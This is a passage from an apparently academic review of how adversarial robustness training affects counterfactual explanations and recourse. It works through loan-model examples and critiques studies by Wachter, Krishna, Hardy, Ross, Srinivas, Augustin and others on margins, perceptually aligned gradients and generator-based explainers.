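Moving the boundary can also increase the margins of people on one side while reducing those of people on the other. Suppose the lender relaxes its model slightly, to 3a + 4b − 9. The refused applicant's l2 margin falls from 0.6 to 0.4, while that of an approved customer at (2, 2) rises from 0.8 to 1. If the lender has three such customers for every such applicant, the average margin rises from 0.75 to 0.85. The model is now more robust by that measure, even though the refused applicant needs a smaller change to be approved. The relaxed model better protects approved customers from losing a loan through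 a small error in their records, but it makes it easier for refused applicants to cheat.

### Searches that stop short

With a linear score and squared l2 distance, the objective of Wachter and colleagues for a step δ is

(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖², where m = s − f(x)

Here w lists the weights, and m is the amount by which the score must rise to reach the target s. Any part of the step at right angles to w adds distance without changing the score, so the best step is t·w for some number t. The objective becomes

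(t‖w‖² − m)² + λt²‖w‖²

Setting its derivative to zero gives t = m / (λ + ‖w‖²), so the step is m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²), the formula used in the earlier comparison with DeepFool. This step covers only a fraction ‖w‖² / (λ + ‖w‖²) of the way to the target. With s = 0 and λ = 5, that fraction is 25/30, so the applicant moved by only 0.5 when she needed 0.6.

Halving all the weights and the constant gives the score 1.5a + 2b − 5. The boundary doesn't move, so the model approves the same people and every true counterfactual is unchanged. But ‖w‖² falls from 25 to 6.25, so the fraction becomes 6.25/11.25 and the step shrinks to about 0.33.

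Aiming past the boundary doesn't solve the problem. With a target of 1 and the same λ, the search on the original model ends at a score of 0.33, and the lender approves the applicant. On the halved model it ends at −0.11, and the lender refuses her, even though the two models make the same decision about any given applicant. Adversarial training of a linear model may well cause this effect, since it penalises large weights. Wachter and colleagues avoid it because they don't keep λ fixed.

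Krishna and colleagues print this formula with an extra factor of λ, as mλw / (λ + ‖w‖²). The extra factor can't be right. With λ = 5, it would move the applicant by (1.5, 2), to a score of 9.5, and the step would shrink to zero as λ did, even though distance matters less as λ falls. They took the formula from Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose preprint states the solution correctly in matrix form but drops a factor of 1/λ when simplifying it in the appendix. The same error led to the preprint's claim of an exact match with DeepFool at a fixed λ. In their own appendix, Krishna and colleagues use the correct version for wide neural networks.

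Searches without a penalty can also fail because of the scale on which the model reports its score. Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, studies the simplest search, a single step along the gradient. The step's length is the distance at which the score would reach zero if it kept rising at its initial rate. On the linear loan model, this step lands exactly on (1.36, 1.48). If the lender reports the cube of the score, every decision stays the same, but the step is only 0.2 and the applicant is still short of approval. If it reports e^f − 1, where f is the original score, the step is about 3.8, more than six times as long as she needs. On COMPAS, German Credit and Adult, Yueksel found that such rescalings could move the one-step method's validity from 0 to 1.

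Yueksel also trained small neural networks with penalties that smooth the score. Developers often use these penalties to try to make models more robust. The table shows the average percentage of refused people whose single step reached the boundary.

| Training | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.6 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Limit on the size of each layer's weights | 10.9 | 26.7 | 99.8 |
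| Penalty on the gradient | 31.7 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Penalty on curvature | 90.9 | 100 | 43.6 |

No pattern holds across the three datasets. The averages also hide wide variation: in nine of the ten runs on COMPAS with limited weights, at most 3.6% of people reached the boundary, and in the tenth everyone did. The cause is mostly curvature, since the step goes far enough if the score bends upwards along the path but falls short if it bends downwards. In a separate set of 80 models, the single step worked for 76.6% of refused people on average. Checking many points along the same path worked for all of them, but took 189 extra queries to the model per person. A low validity figure may therefore mean only that the search used few queries.

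### Costs and validity after adversarial training

Krishna and colleagues directly tested how adversarial training affects recourse. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks at eight values of ε from 0 to 0.3, using German Credit, Adult and a version of COMPAS with 18,876 defendants. They then generated recourse with four methods: the method of Wachter and colleagues; C-CHVAE; Growing Spheres, which samples random points at increasing distances until one gets the desired decision; and ROAR, which looks for recourse that will remain valid if the model changes.

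The average l2 distance between inputs and their counterfactuals rose with ε on all three datasets and was always higher for the adversarially trained models than for the ordinary ones. At ε = 0.3 on Adult, the gap was about the same for deeper and wider networks. Validity fell as ε rose, and on average it reached zero for models trained with ε above 0.2.

The margin argument predicts this increase in distance, and the increase appears with methods that search in quite different ways. The fixed penalty can't explain it, because smaller weights make the penalised step shorter. But the size of the increase is hard to interpret at the largest values of ε. The reported distance is an average over all the recourse that the methods prescribed, and if almost none of it works, that average doesn't measure how much an applicant would have to change to get a loan.

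If a model approves anyone and the person may change every feature, a valid counterfactual exists and a complete search would find it. Greater distance alone therefore can't explain zero validity. Either the searches stopped too soon or the models approved almost nobody. Krishna and colleagues say they measured validity under limited resources, and their plots for Adult show fewer valid points near the original input as ε grows. This suggests that margins widened until the searches could not cross them in the time allowed.

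The robust models may also be giving almost everyone the same label. About 76% of the people in the Adult dataset share one label, so a model that always predicted it would be 76% accurate and perfectly robust, but it would make recourse impossible rather than just harder. Krishna and colleagues report the models' accuracy under attack, which can't rule this out because a constant model also does well on that measure. The share of people each model approves would show whether this is happening.

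Their theorems give less support to the result than the experiments do. For the method of Wachter and colleagues on a linear model, they bound the difference between the two costs by

λ (2‖w‖ + Δ) / (‖w‖ (‖w‖ − Δ))

where w holds the ordinary model's weights and Δ is a limit on how far adversarial training can move them. This restricts the size of the difference without saying which model has the higher cost. Δ also contains a term that doesn't depend on ε, so at ε = 0, where the two models are identical and the difference is zero, the bound is still positive. The proof drops the factor m as well, which is safe only when the score is within 1 of the target. The applicant's is 3 away. The bounds for wide neural networks and for C-CHVAE stay the same if the robust and the ordinary model swap places, so they can't show a direction either.

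According to the theorem on validity, the ordinary model has the higher validity, but only under a condition on how similarly that model scores the two counterfactuals. More than 90% of the test cases met the condition, and the ordinary model had the higher validity in all of those. However, the proof derives the condition from the conclusion, when it needs to derive the conclusion from the condition. It also defines validity as the probability that the model assigns to approval, and smaller weights can lower that probability even for someone safely past the boundary. The case that adversarial training requires larger counterfactuals therefore depends on the margin argument and the experiments.

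### A separate radius for each training case

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same radius ε for every training case. Hardy and colleagues object that some people are naturally close to the decision boundary, and that a small change may really turn them into good borrowers. Training the model to ignore such changes takes away recourse that these people ought to have. The researchers tested two existing forms of adaptive adversarial training, which choose a separate ε for each case.

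The first, instance-adaptive training, attacks each training case within its own radius. The radius grows a little for the next round if the attack fails and shrinks if it succeeds. The second, max-margin training, pushes the boundary away from correctly classified cases, up to a maximum distance, and applies the ordinary loss to misclassified ones. This method therefore never deliberately widens the margin for a person in the training data whom the model wrongly refuses.

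Hardy and colleagues trained seven small neural networks on each of three datasets: Adult, HELOC (9,871 home-equity credit lines) and Give Me Some Credit (150,000 borrowers). One network had ordinary training, two had the adaptive kinds, and four had standard adversarial training with ε at 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They then computed counterfactuals for 1,000 refused people per model with Growing Spheres, C-CHVAE and the method of Wachter and colleagues.

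Both adaptive methods gave recourse that required smaller changes than recourse under standard adversarial training. Max-margin training required almost no more change than ordinary training, and it preserved most of the recourse in which no feature changes by 0.05 or more. Its accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary model, while instance-adaptive training lost about as much accuracy as standard adversarial training with ε between 0.05 and 0.1. Models given standard adversarial training resisted attacks best within the radius they had trained for, but quickly lost their advantage beyond it. The robustness gains from max-margin training were smaller but steadier.

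Hardy and colleagues call the max-margin result unintuitive, and the margin argument gives reason to doubt it. The success rate of an ideal attack at radius 0.05 is the share of people whose margin is at most 0.05. Among refused people, that is also the share who have recourse within 0.05, if the distance is the same and every feature can change. Under those conditions, if fewer attacks within that radius succeed in this group, fewer people have recourse within it.

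The modest robustness gain is probably part of the answer. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how far people were from the decision boundary and found very similar distances under max-margin and ordinary training. The recourse and attack measurements may also cover different people. Recourse was measured for refused applicants, whereas the formula for the attack rate averages over the whole test set, so some of the gain may have gone to people the model already approved. If so, recourse stayed easy because refused applicants, who have the most reason to try to fool the model, could still do so easily. Separate attack rates for refused and approved people would show whether this happened.

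Even so, the experiment is good evidence against using a single large ε. Where training with a fixed radius of 0.2 succeeds, it removes all recourse through smaller changes, even when a change of 0.1 would make someone a better borrower.

### Training models to keep recourse within reach

A lender could also make affordable recourse a goal of training. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, do this by turning adversarial training around. Their objective is

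min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over δ in D of L(θ, x + δ, 1) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, D is the set of changes a person could reasonably make, and 1 is the favourable decision. Training looks for the change in D that comes closest to getting the person approved, then adjusts the model to approve the person after that change, whereas adversarial training looks for the change that hurts the model most. The λ here sets the weight of recourse against accuracy and is unrelated to the penalty in the search. Ross and colleagues speed up training by approximating the loss as linear in δ, which turns the inner search into a problem that standard software can solve quickly.

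They tested this on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a set of bail records, using neural networks with three hidden layers. Recourse could change one feature on COMPAS and two on each of the other datasets, by at most 0.75 standard deviations. On Adult, for example, it could ask people to work longer hours but not shorter ones. The table compares ordinary training with the new objective at λ = 0.8 when Wachter and colleagues' method is used to search for recourse.

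| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new | Refused people with recourse, ordinary | Refused people with recourse, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| COMPAS | 66.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Bail | 64.3% | 62.9% | 31.7% | 100% |
| German Credit | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that recourse improves without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but this is hard to accept for COMPAS, where accuracy falls by ten points. The precision and recall they report also imply that the new COMPAS model gives a favourable decision to about 98% of people, up from about 72%. Providing recourse to everyone refused is therefore a small achievement, because only about 2% of people are refused. Adult is a better test because the share of favourable decisions stays at about a third. There, the share of refused people with recourse more than doubles,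 and accuracy falls by about four points.

The results again show that finding recourse depends heavily on the search method. On the ordinary COMPAS model, the search of Wachter and colleagues found recourse for 57.9% of refused people, a method based on LIME found it for 15.6%, and the fast linear approximation found it for none. On the model trained with the new objective, the fast approximation found recourse for 96.7%, as expected, because the model had trained on that kind of step.

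Ross and colleagues add a statistical guarantee by choosing the decision threshold on held-out data so that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people either get the favourable decision or have recourse. A threshold low enough to approve everybody would also satisfy this, so the loss in performance matters too. On three of the datasets, performance barely fell. On Adult, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.636 to 0.526 for their model and from 0.697 to 0.400 for the ordinary model.

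A more basic risk is that the objective teaches the model to approve the changed record whether or not that person would repay. By Freiesleben's definition, some of this recourse will be adversarial examples that the lender has trained into its own model. Ross and colleagues recognize this risk and offer two checks. On German Credit, recourse consistent with an assumed causal model became more common as λ grew. Classifiers trained to distinguish the changed records from real ones were 47% to 56% accurate, close to chance. The second check is weak because a change of less than one standard deviation in one or two features will rarely make a record look odd, and because the comparison was with real people in general, not with people who had repaid.

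They also tested whether the models had become brittle by adding random noise to the features that recourse could change. The share of decisions that the noise left unchanged fell from 97.6% to 92.6% on Adult and from 97.0% to 92.0% on German Credit, and rose slightly on the other two datasets. Random noise is a mild test, since an attacker would pick the worst direction. Some vulnerability is also unavoidable, because a model that gives a refused person recourse within 0.75 can't be robust at that point within 0.75.

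A model can still be robust within a smaller radius. In the loan model, a lender might want the applicant at (1, 1) to be able to win approval by raising her income alone by 1, but not by any change smaller than 0.5 in l2 distance. The model satisfies both aims, since her margin is 0.6 and an increase of 1 in income is enough. The two aims conflict even less if the model relies mainly on features that people can honestly improve and largely ignores those that they can only fake or can't change. Altmeyer and colleagues achieved something like this with counterfactual training. With some features protected from change, the changes needed for valid counterfactuals shrank by 19% on average, and the models also became more robust to attack.

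## Why robust models can give more plausible counterfactuals

The input must change more to alter a robust model's decision, but the larger change may also be more plausible. A model trained in the ordinary way can react to differences that never occur in its data, and the nearest counterfactual often consists of such a difference. Training for robustness removes much of this sensitivity, although the resulting counterfactuals are not always realistic.

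### Two data points and two rules

Suppose the training data consist of one example of class A, at (−1, 0), and one of class B, at (1, 0). One rule assigns an input to class B when x₁ + 5x₂ is positive. Another does so whenever x₁ is positive, regardless of x₂. Both rules classify both examples correctly.

The two rules give very different counterfactuals. Under the rule x₁ + 5x₂, the shortest path out of class A from (−1, 0) runs in the direction (1, 5) and reaches the boundary at about (−0.96, 0.19). This point is only 0.2 away in l2 distance and still looks like class A. Under the rule x₁, the nearest counterfactual is at (0, 0), which is a distance of 1 away and lies on the line through the data.

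Adversarial training with an l2 radius of 0.5 excludes the rule x₁ + 5x₂, because a change of 0.2 is enough to make it wrong. Ordinary training doesn't exclude it, because x₂ is 0 in both examples, so its weight doesn't affect the loss and stays at its initial value. But an attack can change x₂, so the weight affects the adversarial loss, and adversarial training pushes it towards 0.

If a rule of the form x₁ + kx₂ has margin m at (−1, 0), the nearest counterfactual is √(4 − 3m²) away from the example of class B. This distance is 1.97 for the rule x₁ + 5x₂, 1.80 for a rule with a margin of exactly 0.5, and 1 for the rule x₁. Within this family, more robust rules therefore give counterfactuals closer to the target class.

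Even so, the point (0, 0) is as far from class B's example as from class A's. It lies among the realistic inputs if those fill the line between the examples, but it is not typical of class B. No rule can give both examples a margin above 1, so making the model more robust for both can't fix this. A plausible counterfactual would have to be near (1, 0), but a search for the smallest change stops before it gets that far.

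### Gradients that people can read

The gradient of an image classifier has a value for every pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network, the picture looks mostly like noise. According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), Tsipras and colleagues were the first to notice that the gradients of robust networks match human perception much better. Santurkar and colleagues then used a robust classifier to produce images, although it had been trained only to label them.

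Their procedure closely resembles a search for a counterfactual, because it repeatedly changes an image's pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network, the result is usually a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained one it looks much like the chosen class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input. The effect therefore doesn't depend on adversarial training, and they suggest that it may be a general property of robust classifiers.

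Readable gradients can also help an attacker who is trying to reconstruct training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients used in these attacks are generally more recognisable when the model is more robust.

### Counterfactual images with a fixed budget

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, applied this directly to counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues had fixed the decision they wanted and looked for the smallest change that produces it. Augustin and colleagues instead fix the size of the change and look for the greatest confidence:

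maximise p(t | z) over images z with ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, t is the target class, p(t | z) is the network's confidence that z belongs to t, and ε is the budget.

Comparing models at a fixed budget is fairer, because a robust model's counterfactuals would otherwise travel further and might look better for that reason alone. In the two-point example, a budget of 1 gives a counterfactual at (0, 0) for the rule x₁. For the rule x₁ + 5x₂, the same budget gives one at about (−0.80, 0.98), which is 2.05 from the example of class B and further away than the starting point. Moving further in that direction would make the counterfactual worse.

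Augustin and colleagues compared several kinds of training, including their own method, RATIO. RATIO combines adversarial training with a second set of attacks on unrelated images, training the network to keep its confidence low on these images even after the worst small change. The table gives some results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacks have an l2 radius of 0.5.

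| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

Searching for counterfactuals on the ordinary network immediately raised its confidence in the target class but added only fine-grained noise to the image. On the robust networks, the images gained visible features, such as pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. RATIO and adversarial training with radius 0.5 produced such features about equally well on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, RATIO did better on average than adversarial training when both used a radius of 0.25.

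Features of the new class began to appear at a radius of about 1.0. Augustin and colleagues therefore doubt that developers should demand robustness beyond that radius, since the altered image may really belong to another class. The network trained with radius 0.5 is only 38% accurate under attacks of radius 1.0, but some of the images counted as errors may have a new true label, in which case they would not be adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition.

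The evidence that the explanations improved is weaker than the evidence that the networks did. Augustin and colleagues judged the plausibility of the counterfactual images by eye, without measuring it numerically or testing the images on other viewers.

Adversarial training hardly reduced the network's confidence on unrelated images (last column of the table), and Augustin and colleagues found that such networks could be very confident about an image with no clear features of the class. A counterfactual search that aims for high confidence may therefore stop at an image that shows nothing recognizable.

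Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied how many such images there are. They started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the accepted images varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a single class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the accepted images of more robust networks tended to vary in fewer directions, but even those of the most robust networks varied in far more directions than photographs did. Accepted images began to resemble what people see only for the few classes with the fewest directions.

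The samples began as noise, so the figure of 3,060 mainly reflects how little the noise had to change before the network assigned it the target class. A search that starts from a real photograph may well produce a more plausible image. Still, the result shows that a robust network's confidence does not guarantee that an image is plausible.

### Why robust training favours realistic directions

Srinivas and colleagues explain readable gradients by distinguishing two kinds of small change to an image. Some, such as a slight turn of an animal's head, lead from one realistic image to another and so run along the data manifold. Changes at right angles to these, such as faint static, lead off the manifold. A model is off-manifold robust if it reacts much less to off-manifold changes than to small changes in general.

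To make this precise, they add a small random change u to an input x, and write u_off for the part of u that leads off the manifold. They then compare the average squared effects on the model's output:

average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

A ratio near 0 means unrealistic changes have little effect on the model's output. In the two-point example, if the manifold is the horizontal line through the data, the ratio is 25/26, or about 96%, for the score x₁ + 5x₂ and 0 for the score x₁.

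Srinivas and colleagues define a second ratio, the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. For x₁ + 5x₂ the gradient is (1, 5), so this share is also 25/26. They prove that the two ratios always agree when the random changes are very small. If a model is off-manifold robust, its gradient runs along the manifold, so a short step along the gradient leads to another nearly realistic input.

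This theorem nearly restates a definition, because the gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each direction. It doesn't explain why robust training should make a model insensitive to unrealistic changes in particular, since the usual training methods penalise sensitivity in all directions alike.

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation based on training that penalises the squared length of the gradient. By Pythagoras' theorem, this penalty is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part off it. A model must react to some differences along the manifold to distinguish the classes, but it can stop reacting to differences off the manifold without making more errors on the training data. They argue that training therefore removes the off-manifold part first, just as adversarial training removed the weight on x₂. This can be proved for linear models trained with a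 penalty on large weights, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for neural networks.

Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish between parts of a realistic image. If the task is to tell cats from dogs and the backgrounds are unrelated to the labels, the animal is the signal and the background is a distractor. They prove that the best possible classifier, which uses the exact probability of every image in each class, has gradients that involve only the signal. They tested the idea by adding a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. But when a dataset has many varied classes, the background may help to identify the class, and then even the best possible classifier's gradient need not single out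 the object.

To test the main claim, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and many strengths of robust training. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They measured how readable a gradient was by comparing it with the output of a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can estimate how to change an image to make it more probable for its class. They scored the agreement with a standard measure of visual similarity designed to match human judgement.

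The results fell into three regimes. Weakly robust models were accurate, but they were still highly sensitive to changes off the manifold, and their gradients were hard to read. Stronger robustness training reduced this sensitivity and left sensitivity along the manifold about the same. Srinivas and colleagues call the resulting models "Bayes-aligned", after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one, and their gradients were the most readable. In the excessive regime, even stronger training also made the models insensitive to realistic changes along the manifold, and both accuracy and gradient readability declined.

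The radius can also be too large in the two-point example. If it is 1.5, the regions around the two examples overlap, and no rule can classify every point in both correctly. The linear score with the lowest adversarial loss is then 0 everywhere, so the model no longer distinguishes the classes and has no counterfactuals. A developer who wants plausible counterfactuals should therefore not simply make the model as robust as possible.

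The pattern was consistent across training methods and ten random starts, which is good evidence that moderate robustness helps. The comparison with a diffusion model is less exact. The direction that makes an image more probable for its class makes it look both more like that class than others and more like a natural image of any kind. A classifier's gradient should ideally contain only the first component, so a high similarity score may partly reflect the general texture of natural images.

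### Whether readable gradients make a model robust

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse claim by training networks to have readable gradients without showing them any attacked images. They added to the ordinary loss a penalty for each class:

1 − cos(g, r)

Here g is the gradient of the network's score for that class, and r is a reference direction in which the image should change. The penalty is 0 when g and r point in the same direction.

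They tried several reference directions. The simplest point from the current image towards an example of the other class, such as its average image or its nearest member. A more refined one uses a diffusion model. It takes the direction that makes the image more probable for the class and subtracts the direction that makes the image more probable in general, which removes the part unrelated to telling classes apart.

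The table gives results for one type of network on CIFAR-10. The l2 attacks have a radius of 0.5, and the l-infinity attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

| Training | Accuracy | Under l2 attack | Under l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81% | 47% | 11% |
| Gradients from the diffusion model | 79% | 55% | 24% |
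| Adversarial, l2 | 87% | 61% | 20% |

Training for readable gradients made the networks more robust, though it lowered accuracy more than adversarial training did here. The diffusion method uses extra knowledge about images, which could explain some of its advantage, but the class average doesn't use any and still raised accuracy under l2 attack from 0% to 47%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion method did better than l2 adversarial training both without an attack (75% accuracy against 55%) and under l2 attack (66% against 46%). When Ganz and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty, the gradients became more readable and the networks more robust.

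The two-point example shows why this works and why "imply" is too strong. If a rule's boundary passes through the midpoint (0, 0), its margin at each example equals the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the line through the data, so better alignment increases robustness by the same amount. The rule that assigns class B when x₁ + 0.9 is positive classifies both examples correctly and has a perfectly aligned gradient, but its margin at (−1, 0) is only 0.1. The nearest counterfactual to that example, (−0.9, 0), is on the line through the data and looks almost exactly like class A. A readable gradient gives the right direction for a change but does not determine where the boundary lies. The ordinary loss, which Ganz and colleagues kept, discourages a boundary so close to a training example.

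### Tables, text and sound

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that it does not extend to other kinds of data, where the features robust models rely on need not match patterns people can perceive. Adversarial training could then make a model harder to explain. The warning is reasonable, but Cresswell reports no experiment, and the works he cites for the mismatch are about attacks on reading-comprehension and speech-recognition systems.

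*Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Appachi Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, directly tests whether robust models give more plausible counterfactuals for tabular data. Appachi Senthilkumar trained small networks on handwritten digits and on California housing data with eight features. For each dataset, he trained one network normally and three adversarially, at increasing strengths. He generated counterfactuals with a method designed to be faithful to the model, and measured their implausibility as the average distance to the 100 nearest real examples of the target class.

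For some counterfactuals, he stopped the search as soon as the network favoured the target class, so they lay near the decision boundary. For others, he continued until further changes made almost no difference, to find what the network had learned as typical of the class. Lower figures in the table mean more plausible counterfactuals, but the distance measure differs between the two datasets, so figures are comparable only within a dataset.

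| Data and training | Accuracy | Implausibility near the boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits, strongest adversarial | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, weakest adversarial | 84.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, strongest adversarial | 77.1% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

For digits, robust training made counterfactuals more plausible both near the decision boundary and further beyond it, with a much larger improvement further out. For housing, it reduced implausibility near the boundary by up to 29% but increased it further out. Appachi Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the network's representation of a typical case away from the real data. The rule x₁ shows how a model can separate two classes well without learning where either of them lies. Its score keeps rising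 beyond (1, 0), the example of class B, so a search for ever higher scores continues past that example.

The result near the boundary is more relevant to recourse, since applicants usually want the smallest change that works. It agrees with a newer test by Altmeyer and colleagues, whose counterfactual training has one part that compares counterfactuals with real examples and another that trains against adversarial examples. Using the adversarial part alone had a mixed but mostly positive effect on plausibility across nine datasets. The effect was substantial on the real tabular datasets, which included the California housing data and three about income or credit. The team's searches also stopped once the network reached a set level of confidence, instead of continuing until its output levelled off. Altmeyer co-supervised the thesis, so the two studies are not fully independent.

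The account by Srinivas and colleagues suggests why the benefit might be smaller for tables. Robust training helps by removing a model's sensitivity to unrealistic changes. A photograph can be changed in thousands of unrealistic ways, but a table with a few features may allow hardly any such changes. If real applicants have almost every combination of income and savings, nearly every small change to the loan model's inputs is realistic. Robust training can then only make the model less sensitive to differences between real applicants, some of which affect whether they repay. A table with many closely related features, such as several measures of the same debt, allows more unrealistic changes, because changing one of these features without the others would give an unrealistic record.

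## Whether plausibility should come from the model or from the explainer

A lender that wants realistic counterfactual explanations can train its model so that a plain search for the nearest approved record finds a realistic one. Alternatively, it can leave the model alone and restrict the explainer to realistic records. This is more convenient, and much recent research on images does it. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, attribute this to robust models being harder to train and often much less accurate, even though they give more coherent counterfactuals. But an explainer restricted to realistic records may produce sensible advice from a fragile model and so hide its fragility.

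### Searching only among realistic inputs

REVISE, a method that Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, searches among the codes of a generative model, as C-CHVAE does. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a record into a code and a decoder G turns a code back into a record. REVISE looks for the code z that minimises

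L(f(G(z)), y′) + λ d(x, G(z))

Here L measures how far the model's output is from the desired decision y′, and d is the distance from the original record x. The search starts at the applicant's code, takes gradient steps, and stops when the model approves the decoded record. Joshi and colleagues argue that the smallest change that gets the applicant approved, perhaps a jump in income, may be one that people in her circumstances rarely manage. Searching through realistic records may lead to a more achievable change, such as higher monthly payments.

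The results on credit data were mixed. For one client who a linear model predicted would default, the method of Ustun and colleagues recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. For the same client, but with a neural network as the predictor, REVISE spread its changes over seven features. But it recommended a latest bill of about 2,060 and a highest bill over the last six months of about 1,549, which is impossible if the latest bill is one of the six. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction themselves.

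Some of the recommended changes may have nothing to do with the decision. An autoencoder rarely reproduces a record exactly, so encoding and decoding can alter it before the search begins. Joshi and colleagues varied λ, the penalty on distance, from 0.00001 to 10 on the linear model, and the average distance between original and recommended records stayed between 3,607 and 3,608. If the search had caused that distance, a millionfold increase in the penalty should have reduced it, so the autoencoder probably caused most of it.

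Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from an ordinary attack on an image classifier and filter it. They look for an image x′ that minimises

L(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ d(x, x′)

The filter F adds a little noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. Faint adversarial patterns tend to disappear along with the noise, so the attack has to make changes that survive the filter, such as reshaping the mouth. Afterwards, the method finds the regions that changed most, restores the rest of the original photograph, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

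The classifier's weights stay the same, but the filter and classifier together behave like a more robust model. On photographs of faces and road scenes, the original classifier gave at least 95% of the finished images the intended label. On three pairs of animal classes from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the rate ranged from 47% to 97%.

### What a realistic counterfactual can hide

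Suppose again that the loan model gives a weight of 12 to the number of pets an applicant claims to own. In the lender's records, savings always equal income and nobody has pets. A plain search from (1, 1, 0) finds an approval only 0.23 away, mostly by adding pets. A generator trained on these records would offer only records of the form (z, z, 0), and the nearest one the model approves is (1.43, 1.43, 0), which is 0.61 away. If the lender then removes the weight on pets, the plain search gives a different answer, but the generator-based explanation stays the same. That explanation gives the applicant accurate advice for both models, but an auditor who sees only the advice can't tell which model is easy to cheat.

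In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that generative methods explain one black box with another. When a counterfactual scan shows a tumour, the viewer can't easily tell whether the tumour's appearance comes from the classifier, the generator or a quirk of the search. They argue that an audit doesn't need realism, because an auditor wants to know if a small change with no medical meaning can produce a diagnosis.

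Their own method uses no generator. For a scan that the classifier labels healthy, it finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and identifies a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that diagnosis. It then shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until the diagnosis changes. On brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, the results were closer to the originals than those of generative methods. These small changes show an auditor how little it takes to change the diagnosis, but a patient would learn little from them about the disease.

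Generator-based explanations can still expose real flaws. Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces. One learned from a standard collection, and the other from a selection in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. When REVISE changed the hair colour, it altered the person's apparent gender significantly more often for the second classifier. Both tests used the same autoencoder, so the difference must come from the classifiers. However, most blond people in the standard collection are also women, so the autoencoder may link hair colour with gender too. Someone with only one classifier to examine couldn't separate its influence from the autoencoder's.

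Jeanneret and colleagues tested their explanations on real people. Many of their counterfactuals for an age classifier added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown, and the frown changed the classifier's answer from young to old. Their counterfactuals for smiling suggested that the classifier relied on high cheekbones. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. These are genuine weaknesses, but the filter could reveal them only because frowns and high cheekbones occur in real photographs. It is designed to remove faint static, so the explanations would not show that a classifier is sensitive to it.

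Restricting the search to realistic changes does not rule out adversarial examples either. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier can also respond erratically to small changes along the data manifold, and that a search for the smallest realistic change may exploit this. They train a smoother copy of the classifier, partly on adversarial examples, and use it to guide the search until the original classifier changes its decision. This gives the explainer some of the benefits of robust training without reducing the original classifier's accuracy. But the copy, like the generator, then influences which counterfactual a person sees.

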